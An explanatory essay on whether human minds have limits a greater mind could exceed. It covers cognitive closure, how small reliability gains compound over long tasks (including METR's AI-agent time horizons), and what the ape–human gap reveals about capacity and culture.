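The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to the comparison with animals because people can state the questions that supposedly defeat them, whereas monkeys are not baffled by electrons because they cannot understand questions about them. Boudry and colleagues quote his later remark that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question will "set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

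McGinn's paper contains a reply. The philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of what we have sensed. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he imagines a mind that does work this way. It could never think of atoms, because it has never perceived one. It could still notice that a gas in a sealed vessel presses harder as it gets hotter, and understand the question of why, but it could never form the answer, which depends on atoms.

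Mathematics shows that being able to express a question does not guarantee being able to answer it. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. A reasoner limited to those axioms could ask whether such a statement is true but never settle it. People can adopt new axioms, and it is not known whether they face a comparable limit.

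Dennett's point has more force when there is a way to check answers to the question. A child can ask what stars are made of without knowing what would count as a good answer, but physicists know a good deal about what a theory of quantum gravity must do. It must match general relativity for planets and quantum mechanics for atoms, and give consistent predictions where both matter. If the theory can be written in symbols that people can use, and people could test any candidate in a finite time, then a blind search through every possible string of symbols would eventually find it. Under those assumptions, people could find the theory, but they might not understand it. This argument applies less well to McGinn's example, because there is no agreed test for a theory of consciousness.

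### Four kinds of limit

People might fail to explain something because they cannot get the evidence. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give the example of whatever lies beyond the edge of the visible universe. Any observer in our place would be equally ignorant of it, however intelligent, so this ignorance isn't cognitive closure. The inability to predict a truly random event isn't cognitive closure either.

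A second possibility is that human minds cannot represent the answer. McGinn's cognitive closure is a limit of this kind, and so is a finite automaton's inability to match long rows of brackets.

People may also be able to write down an answer but not hold enough of it in mind at once to see how it works. Boudry and colleagues mention the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges it has, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube.

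Finally, people may be able to represent and understand an answer but not find it in the time they have, as when a proof is easy to check but would take trillions of years to find.

*Human intelligence* (Boudry, 2019) begins its discussion of our limits with the failure to unify general relativity and quantum mechanics. Any of the four, or a mixture of them, could explain that failure. McGinn himself writes that long failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive" evidence of closure.

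### Notation, instruments and colleagues

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses the second kind of limit with the third. They call us representationally closed to a property if we can never produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if we can never grasp it intuitively. Either can occur without the other. People can grasp Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, although it is false. Conversely, physicists use Schrödinger's equation to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately, though many cannot make intuitive sense of a particle being in two places at once. McGinn describes heads spinning and theories that seem bizarre, but Vlerick and Boudry reply that this shows at most that we could not intuitively grasp the true theory of consciousness, which scientists might still discover.

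This is a little unfair to the 1989 paper, in which McGinn argues about how people form theories as well as how puzzled they feel. But his argument does depend on what he and his readers can imagine. He asks them to think of an observable feature of the brain that would make its link with consciousness intelligible, and he expects them to fail. A reader in 1600 would also have failed to think of a feature of space that explained why apples fall. McGinn's claim that people form theoretical concepts by extending what they observe also fits quantum mechanics badly, because its standard description of a particle uses complex numbers whose squared sizes give probabilities, which are very remote from anything people see.

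Vlerick adds that McGinn and Fodor judge the mind without considering the tools it uses. McGinn compares our mental powers with our physical ones, saying that we walk easily, swim with effort and shouldn't attempt to fly. Vlerick answers that people do fly, in aeroplanes. Instruments turn X-rays into pictures, mathematical notation makes long calculations possible, and scientists build on the work of colleagues and earlier generations.

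Tools can also change the way people think. Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other, but Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago, who might have reported that a species evolved for slow movement and weak gravity would never understand curved space-time. Humans have since come to understand it without any significant change in their biology.

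Chomsky (2009), in *The Mysteries of Nature*, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the history of physics. Newton considered it absurd that one body should act on another across empty space, but his own theory of gravity seemed to require it. Chomsky argues that scientists responded by giving up on making the world intelligible and settling for intelligible theories about it. If he is right, science can achieve a great deal even if parts of the world remain permanently mysterious to us.

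Some evidence suggests that physicists have done more than get used to strange ideas. According to Boudry and colleagues, experts in quantum mechanics can often predict what sort of result a calculation will give, and can sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Familiarity with the vocabulary would not give them that ability. General relativity also provided a sort of answer to Newton's puzzle. In that theory, changes in gravity spread through space at the speed of light, so distant bodies do not act on each other directly.

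Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to feel like a swamp, where each step takes more effort, rather than a wall. They also demand that anyone who declares a question closed to human minds show that no possible combination of tools, present or future, would help. Nobody could show that, but it is also impossible to show that some combination will always help. Vlerick's own conclusion is more modest. He accepts that parts of the world may be closed to us and denies only that our biological constraints imply this.

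### A proof that nobody can read

Suppose each whole number from 1 up to some limit must be coloured either red or blue, and three numbers may not all have the same colour if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third. For example, 3, 4 and 5 may not all have the same colour, because 9 + 16 = 25. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that 7,824 is the highest limit for which this is possible.

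The first half is easy to check, because they produced a colouring that works. For the second half they had to rule out every colouring of 7,825 numbers, and there are more than 10^2355. Their program eliminated enormous groups of colourings at once. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red. When a chain of such deductions requires some number to be both red and blue, the program can discard every colouring that begins that way. The search took about two days on a supercomputer and left a record of about 200 terabytes, which a separate, simpler program checked. A person reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read it.

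A child could follow any of the simple colour deductions. The three researchers understand the method and why a correct record rules out every colouring. But nobody has explained why the colouring first fails at 7,825, rather than at 7,000 or 9,000, except by pointing to the record.

Boudry and colleagues would look for understanding in the group. They say that probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. This is plausible for the Higgs boson because each part of the work has people who understand it and can explain it to the others. But no human has ever looked at most of the colouring proof, so nobody can explain those parts to anyone else. The checking program checked every step, but it did so by applying fixed rules, which few people would call understanding.

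In this case people know that something is true and why they should trust the proof, but they don't understand why it is true. That is enough for Vlerick and Boudry, who ask whether science can arrive at true theories, but not for Deutsch, whose claim is about understanding.

A greater mind might find a short explanation for the number 7,825 and teach it to us. But there may be only a long explanation. A mind with enough memory might grasp it as a whole, as we grasp a proof with four cases. That mind would need no concept that we lack, but it would understand something that no human could without an enlarged brain.

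### Kind or degree

If closure is real, a higher mind could have concepts that we cannot form, and so differ from ours in kind. But McGinn's version does not support the idea that a modest increase in intelligence would solve our hardest problems. He says in a footnote that our descendants, however large their frontal lobes, would still be stumped by consciousness if they formed concepts of the physical and mental world as we do. Chomsky likewise imagines that an intelligence which is "differently structured", and not just more powerful, might find our mysteries simple. The difference in structure might still be small, since a finite automaton needs only a tape and a suitable table of rules to become a universal machine.

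If we are limited only by search and memory, a higher mind would differ from ours in degree. We could write down any theory it had and check it piece by piece. But it might find theories that we would never reach in practice, and see at a glance how an argument works when we can confirm only that each step is correct.

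## How a small gain in capacity can produce a large gain in achievement

A mind that differed from ours only in degree could still achieve far more if achievement rises steeply with capacity. How steeply it rises depends on the kind of work. A "small gain" here means one that can be counted, such as one fewer error per hundred steps.

### Long chains of steps

Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. One wrong line can ruin a long calculation. Let p be the per-step reliability, the chance of getting any one step right, and n the number of steps. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, then

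chance of success = p^n

At 99 per cent reliability, a reasoner gets through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent the figure is 61 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is 90 per cent. Solving for n gives the length of task that a reasoner can complete with a chosen chance of success s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Per-step reliability | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at even odds |
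|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

When errors are rare, the number of steps a person has an even chance of completing without a mistake is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. A test made up of single steps would show little difference between the first two rows.

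*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies this to large language models, the AI systems that write text one fragment, or token, at a time. Suppose the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing doubles every year, from 8 steps to 16, 32, 64 and 128. Its reliability per step then rises from 91.7 per cent to 95.8, 97.9, 98.9 and 99.5. Someone who tracked only the reliability would think that progress was slowing to a stop.

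They also tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary pairing five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it received a word and had to add the matching number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

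The models did worse because their reliability fell as they went along. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes of its own at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. With at least 80 per cent accuracy, GPT-5 could add up to 2,176 numbers in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet up to 432. If the formula held, these results would imply one error in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,940 for Claude, a difference of 0.04 percentage points in reliability. Newer models have overtaken both.

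The formula also fails when a reasoner can recognise and repair mistakes. Someone who is 99 per cent reliable at each step, and can tell a right final answer from a wrong one, has about a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 steps in five independent attempts, about the same as one attempt at 99.9 per cent reliability. Starting again works poorly for longer tasks, since with 1,000 steps she would need about 16,000 attempts to reach even odds. But if she can check her work after every 100 steps, she needs an average of 2.7 attempts at each stage, or about 27 for all ten stages. Reliability therefore matters most in long work that offers few chances to check it.

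### Testing the chain model on AI agents

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI agents (models equipped with tools) on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which its chance of success on this curve is 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined in the same way.

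The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. On the model he describes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of h succeeds at a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is p^n with n counting minutes instead of steps. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work therefore has only a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

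The model predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). The best agent in METR's original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the 80 per cent horizons at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50 per cent ones, and later AI models fit the prediction worse. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder reported METR's figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.09. The predicted 80 per cent horizon is 93 minutes. METR puts the 50 per cent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and the business scholar Ethan Mollick has given its 80 per cent horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, so the ratio is at most 0.19.

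These figures are rough. The suite used for the Opus 4.5 figures had only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, which METR increased to 31 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Still, the ratios all fall on the same side of the prediction.

Ord has since given up the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses a more flexible curve:

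S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimates k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With the same 50 per cent horizon, people would therefore do better than the agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. The ratio of the two horizons on this curve is 0.32^(1/k), which is 0.15 for k = 0.6. Ord cautions that METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, yet their 99 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 20.

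A low ratio can also arise because tasks differ in difficulty, so it doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50 per cent horizon is 87 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.16.

METR's records suggest that an AI model's success depends a good deal on the particular task. METR says that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the expected 60 per cent or so if the runs were independent.

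Zhao proves that METR's curves alone cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, and therefore also examines repeated runs. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, two successes at a task were more common than one success at a task twice as long. This is evidence against a falling failure rate, but it depends on assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified from the data, and the newer data give a less consistent result.

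How much an agent gains from greater reliability depends on why it fails. If it fails only through occasional slips, halving the rate of slips will roughly double the length of task it can manage. But making fewer slips won't help with a task that contains a step the agent can never do. The formula p^n treats every step as equally hard, so it overstates what a gain in reliability will achieve on such tasks.

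### Sudden jumps in a score

Steady improvement at each step of a task can also look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer and gets credit only if all ten tokens are right. As its accuracy on each token rises from 60 per cent to 70, 80, 90 and 99 per cent, its score rises from 0.6 per cent to 3, 11, 35 and 90 per cent. The model seems unable to do the task when its accuracy on each token is 70 per cent or lower.

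Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), listed many tasks on which smaller models performed at about chance level and models above a certain size did much better. They called these abilities emergent because they could not be predicted from the results of smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often produced the apparent jumps. On one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly with size.

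Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next token. On some tests, the models performed no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that allow for gradual improvement.

A jump that comes from the scoring rule can still matter in practice. A proof with one false step does not establish its conclusion, and a program with one wrong character may not run. In such cases exact match measures the achievement people care about, while partial credit better measures the underlying capacity. Both groups could therefore be right about arithmetic, since the models' capacity may have grown smoothly while their usefulness as calculators jumped.

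### Factors that multiply

In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain why some scientists in the same laboratory publish many times as much as others. He suggested that publishing a paper depends on about eight things. A scientist must think of a good problem, work on it effectively, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write well, learn from criticism, be determined enough to submit the paper, and persist with revisions. If output is proportional to the product of the eight factors, someone who is 50 per cent better at each will produce

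1.5^8 ≈ 25.6

times as much. An improvement of only 10 per cent in each factor would more than double output.

The size of the effect depends on how many of the factors improve. An advantage of 50 per cent in one factor raises output by only 50 per cent. Determination to submit a paper is hardly a cognitive capacity, and if a cleverer mind had that advantage on only the first five factors, its output would be 7.6 times as high. It also matters whether the factors are correlated. Suppose that one scientist in ten has a 50 per cent advantage on any given factor. If the factors are independent, only one in 100 million will have it on all eight. If a single underlying capacity raises them all, such people will be much more common, and a machine with more of that capacity would gain on every factor at once.

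The psychologist Arthur Jensen applied the same idea to outstanding achievement in *Giftedness and Genius*, proposing that genius is high ability multiplied by high productivity and high creativity. He observes that test scores follow a bell curve, but counts of publications, patents and musical compositions do not, since most people produce few and a handful produce a great many. The logarithms of these counts do follow a bell curve. Multiplying many independent factors would produce this pattern, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve.

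Jensen calls his account speculative, and the lopsided counts are only weak evidence for it. Early success could produce a similar pattern by making later success easier, for example if a scientist with one good paper gets better students and equipment, and so writes more good papers. Jensen also describes ability as a threshold that people must pass before genius is possible. This fits awkwardly with his formula, which multiplies ability by other factors, so that more ability always brings more achievement. If ability matters only up to a threshold, a mind far above it would gain nothing from its extra ability through this mechanism.

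### Ideas that have to be held together

The psychologist Graeme Halford measures the difficulty of a mental step by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person must relate to one another at the same time. "A is taller than B" relates two variables, "2 + 3 = 5" relates three, and a proportion such as "2 is to 3 as 6 is to 9" relates four. If a step requires r variables and a mind can relate at most m, then

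the step is possible if m ≥ r, and impossible otherwise

In an experiment that Halford and colleagues published in 2005, people experienced in interpreting data had to say how several factors combined to affect a result. One simple problem was whether people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones was stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. Participants did clearly worse with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. Each additional two-valued factor doubles the number of combinations, from 16 with four factors to 32 with five. Halford concluded that adults can relate about four variables at once.

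A mind that could relate five variables at once could take steps that no human can take without help. There might be many such steps, because people have had centuries to solve the problems that require four variables or fewer, and the problems that remain may include many that need five.

The limit is less strict than the formula implies, because people can often reduce the number of variables they must consider at once. They can combine distance and time into speed and treat it as one variable, write down intermediate results, or divide a step into smaller ones. But someone who thinks only of speed can no longer see how distance and time change separately. The five-variable problem is therefore out of reach for someone limited to four variables only if nobody can find a way to combine its variables or divide it into steps without losing the relationships needed to solve it.

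The fact that people have failed to solve a problem doesn't show that solving it takes more capacity. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that he got a reputation for solving integrals that had defeated people at MIT and Princeton. He credited a method he had learned from a book, which courses there seldom taught. Anyone who had been taught the method could have used it.

### Competition

In competition, a small advantage can decide who gets almost everything. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). A listener would not accept ten mediocre performances of a song in place of one excellent one. A singer can also record a song once and sell it to millions. If every listener buys only the best recording, a singer who is 1 per cent better than her rivals will make all the sales.

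The listeners, however, are only 1 per cent better off than if she had never sung. Rosen's model is about rewards, which can be a poor measure of what a person adds to the world. Scientists also give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A physicist who finds a theory a month before her rivals may become famous for it, though without her the world would have waited only another month. She adds much more if nobody else would have found the theory for a century.

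Repeated competition can also magnify a small advantage. If a player has a chance p of winning each game, her average lead after n games is n(2p − 1), which grows in proportion to n. The typical random variation around that lead is 2√(np(1 − p)), which grows only with the square root of n. A 100-point advantage in Elo rating gives a chess player about 64 per cent of the points. If there are no draws and the games are independent, she will win a match of five games about 75 per cent of the time, a match of 21 games about 91 per cent of the time, and a match of 101 games almost always.

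An essay on Edge, a website for writing about science, describes the same effect in intelligence tests. Chance strongly affects whether someone answers any one question correctly. But over many questions the chance effects tend to cancel out, while the small contribution of general intelligence to each answer adds up. The author compares this to a casino, which profits from slightly favorable odds over many bets.

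Repetition helps only if the trials are numerous and fairly independent. A slightly better investor who puts all her money into one company has made one bet, however many shares she buys. A laboratory that works on a single theory for thirty years has also made one bet, and its rivals may succeed with a theory that looked less promising but happens to be right.

### Where a better mind gains little

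Some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that extra speed makes little difference. The better of the two methods for finding the shortest round trip through n cities takes roughly n² × 2^n steps. If a computer can handle 30 cities in 15 minutes, one twice as fast would need slightly more than 15 minutes for 31, and one a thousand times as fast could handle only 39 in the same time. For such problems, achievement rises with the logarithm of speed, so each doubling adds about the same small amount.

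This result holds only while the method stays the same. Checking every possible trip through 30 cities would take more than 10^30 steps, while the better method needs about 10^12. Finding that method helped more with problems of this size than making the computer a thousand trillion times as fast would have. So a mind that only thinks faster may achieve little more on a problem where one with better ideas could achieve much more.

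Thinking may also be only a small part of the work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation does nothing for the rest. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

A ten-year research project might consist of two years of thinking and eight years of building equipment and waiting for results, so that f is 0.2. If the researchers think twice as fast, the project takes nine years, a speed-up of 1.11. If they think ten times as fast, it takes 8.2 years. With infinitely fast thought it would take eight years, a speed-up of 1.25. If thinking took up 90 per cent of the time, the maximum speed-up would be 10, and if it took up 99 per cent, the maximum would be 100.

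Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that slow experiments and similar bottlenecks will at first limit what even very intelligent machines can do. But Amdahl's formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, and a better mind might see that half the experiments are unnecessary. If the project then needed only four years of equipment and waiting, and thinking took no time, it would finish 2.5 times as fast. The gain from intelligence would depend on how many experiments good judgement can replace, which is probably far more in pure mathematics than in testing a drug whose side effects take years to appear.

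## What the gap between apes and humans shows

A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has the same basic design, yet only humans do physics. Some people conclude that a modest increase in cognitive capacity can transform what a species achieves, and that a similar increase above the human level might do so again.

This argument assumes that human brains are ape brains with more capacity, and that this extra capacity is why humans have achieved more. But human brains might have an ability that ape brains lack altogether, or our achievements might come mainly from knowledge that people pass on to one another.

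The threefold difference in brain size between apes and humans is also very large compared with the differences between people. Human brain size varies with a standard deviation of about 10 per cent. It takes between eleven and twelve successive increases of 10 per cent to triple a brain's size, and nobody has a brain that far above the average. Brain size is, however, only a rough guide to cognitive capacity.

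### Degree or kind

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between the minds of humans and the higher animals is one of "degree and not of kind". But he also called this difference "enormous", in a passage that the psychologist Derek Penn quotes in *why are we so odd?!* (2011).

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. Many animals can learn about relations they perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but Penn and his co-authors think only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

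Several species seem to pass a test of this ability. An animal shown two identical objects, AA, must choose another identical pair, BB, over CD, and an animal shown two different objects, EF, must choose GH over JJ. But Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could pass by choosing the display that looks about as varied as the sample. In one experiment, two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons also did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different.

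Entropy, a measure of variety, explains the pattern. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂(n) bits, so 16 different icons have 4 bits and two have only 1. Identical icons have zero, however many there are. A baboon that relied on variety would therefore find it hard to tell two different icons from two identical ones.

This is good evidence about how those baboons solved the task, but weaker evidence that no animal could solve it as people do. Wasserman (2008) replied in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they first had the experiences that prepare children for it. Learning symbols seems to be one such experience. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at comparing relations, and children under four often succeed only when someone gives them a word for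 the relation.

The two positions are also closer than they appear. Penn and colleagues say that humans and animals differ in how closely they approximate a "physical symbol system", which builds and transforms structured expressions by rule, as a computer program does. They accept that evolution must have crossed the gap without an impossible leap. Another reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), argues that the gap looks like a break only because all our closest relatives have died out. If every intermediate species were alive, each might differ only slightly from the next, even though those at the two ends still differed in kind.

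### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts the cells in a brain by dissolving the tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Her method gives an average of about 86 billion neurons for a human brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a paper from her group, reports that the human brain follows every scaling rule the group has found for primates. It has the mass expected for its number of neurons, and the expected share of them in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception, planning and reasoning. Only the total number of neurons is remarkable, at about three times that of a gorilla or an orangutan, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

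The total number of neurons in the brain is not enough to explain human achievement, and the number in the cortex may be a better guide. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the number of cortical neurons at 12 to 16 billion in humans and 6 to 11 billion in whales and elephants.

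Even this ranking is uncertain, because in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons, roughly twice as many as a human. If they are right, a large number of cortical neurons doesn't guarantee technology. But whales have no hands and cannot light a fire, so their lack of technology is weak evidence against great cognitive capacity.

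Some parts of the human brain also grew proportionally more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements in which the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. Other researchers think this follows a trend already present in apes. Neuron counts also cannot show how the neurons are connected, so they make it plausible that humans have more of the same machinery but don't rule out an important change in how it is organised.

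### What more capacity could do

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that a general, inherited increase in information capacity would be enough to produce language, mathematics, complex tools and an understanding of other minds. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. On their account, no special new ability is needed to explain human uniqueness.

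Their evidence includes large differences on tasks that seem to need none of these abilities. In one, the subject sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds 96. In a task of telling sequences apart, people reached 90 per cent accuracy in 30 trials and macaques in 400. On another memory test, monkeys forgot about three times as fast as people, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys.

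These comparisons probably exaggerate the difference in capacity. A four-year-old already knows what "different" means and can tell herself the rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's speed partly to instruction. The results also fit Penn and colleagues' proposal that humans have a special ability to represent relations, since such an ability would help them find the odd one out.

Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in degree could become a difference in kind. A learner must hold four items in mind to see that ABAB repeats a pattern, because the first three items don't yet repeat AB. To test this more generally, they used a computer model that looks for rules in sequences of symbols. They compared the length of each sequence with the length of the shortest program that could produce it. If the program is shorter, the sequence has a pattern worth learning. Below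 about four or five items, there was generally no shorter program, so even an ideal learner could only memorise the sequence. With slightly more memory, a learner could begin to find rules and apply them to new sequences.

They also appeal to theorems about computers, but these give less support. One is that a machine whose memory grows too slowly as its inputs get longer can do no more than a finite automaton. Another is that machines can solve more problems if their memory grows faster. Both concern how memory grows with the size of the problem, but an ape's brain and a human's are each a fixed size. A finite automaton with three times the memory is still a finite automaton, though it can match longer rows of brackets. The ABAB argument is more relevant because it concerns a fixed number of items.

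Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly and that researchers still need to test whether it causes the differences. Their theory shows how more capacity could have been enough, but it does not establish that nothing else changed.

### Apes and small children on the same test

If humans differed from apes only in general capacity, children should outperform apes by similar amounts on many kinds of task. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing suitable tools. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

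| Average correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | **68%** | **68%** | **59%** |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | **74%** | **36%** | **33%** |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

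The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, although they were good at different things. When a reward was out of reach, 74 per cent of the chimpanzees used a stick to get it, compared with 23 per cent of the children. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, rather than simply more general intelligence.

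Much of the social gap comes from a single task with three trials, which tested learning by watching. Without it, the average gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20 on the other two social scales. The children also did better than the apes at most of the tasks about causes, but not at the one with the stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human skill may be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to the view of Penn and colleagues.

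Age is a more serious problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children had most of their mental development ahead of them. Cantlon told Nautilus that monkeys and apes mature much faster than people, and that a one-year-old monkey is as good as a three-year-old child at picking the cup with more food. So the fact that toddlers tied with apes that were mostly much older doesn't show that adults of the two species have equal capacity for physical reasoning. Older children do much better than the apes, but by then they have had years of teaching as well as brain growth, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

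Greater general capacity might first appear as better social learning. Someone learning by watching has to keep up with the demonstrator, while someone experimenting alone can go at her own pace. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a study in which some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied the first two stages of opening a puzzle box, but only the children, aged three and four, managed all three stages. A mind that can remember longer sequences can copy longer procedures, even if it has no special skill for dealing with others.

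### Knowledge that accumulates

People who learn from others don't have to start from the beginning. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, compare human culture to a ratchet. Each generation learns the practices and tools of the last, improves some of them and passes them on. They suggest, as a thought experiment, that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much as an ape does. Few people would expect such a child to invent arithmetic.

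Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes a similar view held by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations, in a kind of "cultural brain". His book *The Secret of Our Success* discusses explorers who got into trouble in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that was a staple food of the Yandruwandha people, but apparently did not know how to prepare it safely. Their intelligence did not make up for lacking a method that others had worked out over generations.

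*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) relates this to the limits on any one person. Each of us has much less than a million hours of experience to learn from, and one brain that cannot copy its contents directly into another. Language, teaching and writing partly overcome these limits.

A small improvement in passing on knowledge could have a large effect. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and inherits a fraction f of what the previous generation knew. The total eventually settles at 1/(1 − f) units, so raising f from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total from 10 units to 100. Doubling what each generation discovers would only double the total. The same arithmetic applies to a system whose ideas lead to further ideas.

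Knowledge also helps people make discoveries. If it leads to enough discoveries to make up for what each generation loses, the total can grow forever. Individuals from two species on either side of that threshold might be almost indistinguishable, yet only one species would eventually develop science.

The timing of human history fits this account. People have had brains of about the modern size for some 300,000 years, but mathematical physics is only a few centuries old. As far as anyone knows, Newton had no more innate capacity than many people who lived 50,000 years before him. So most of the difference in achievement between a chimpanzee and a physicist arose after human brains reached their present size.

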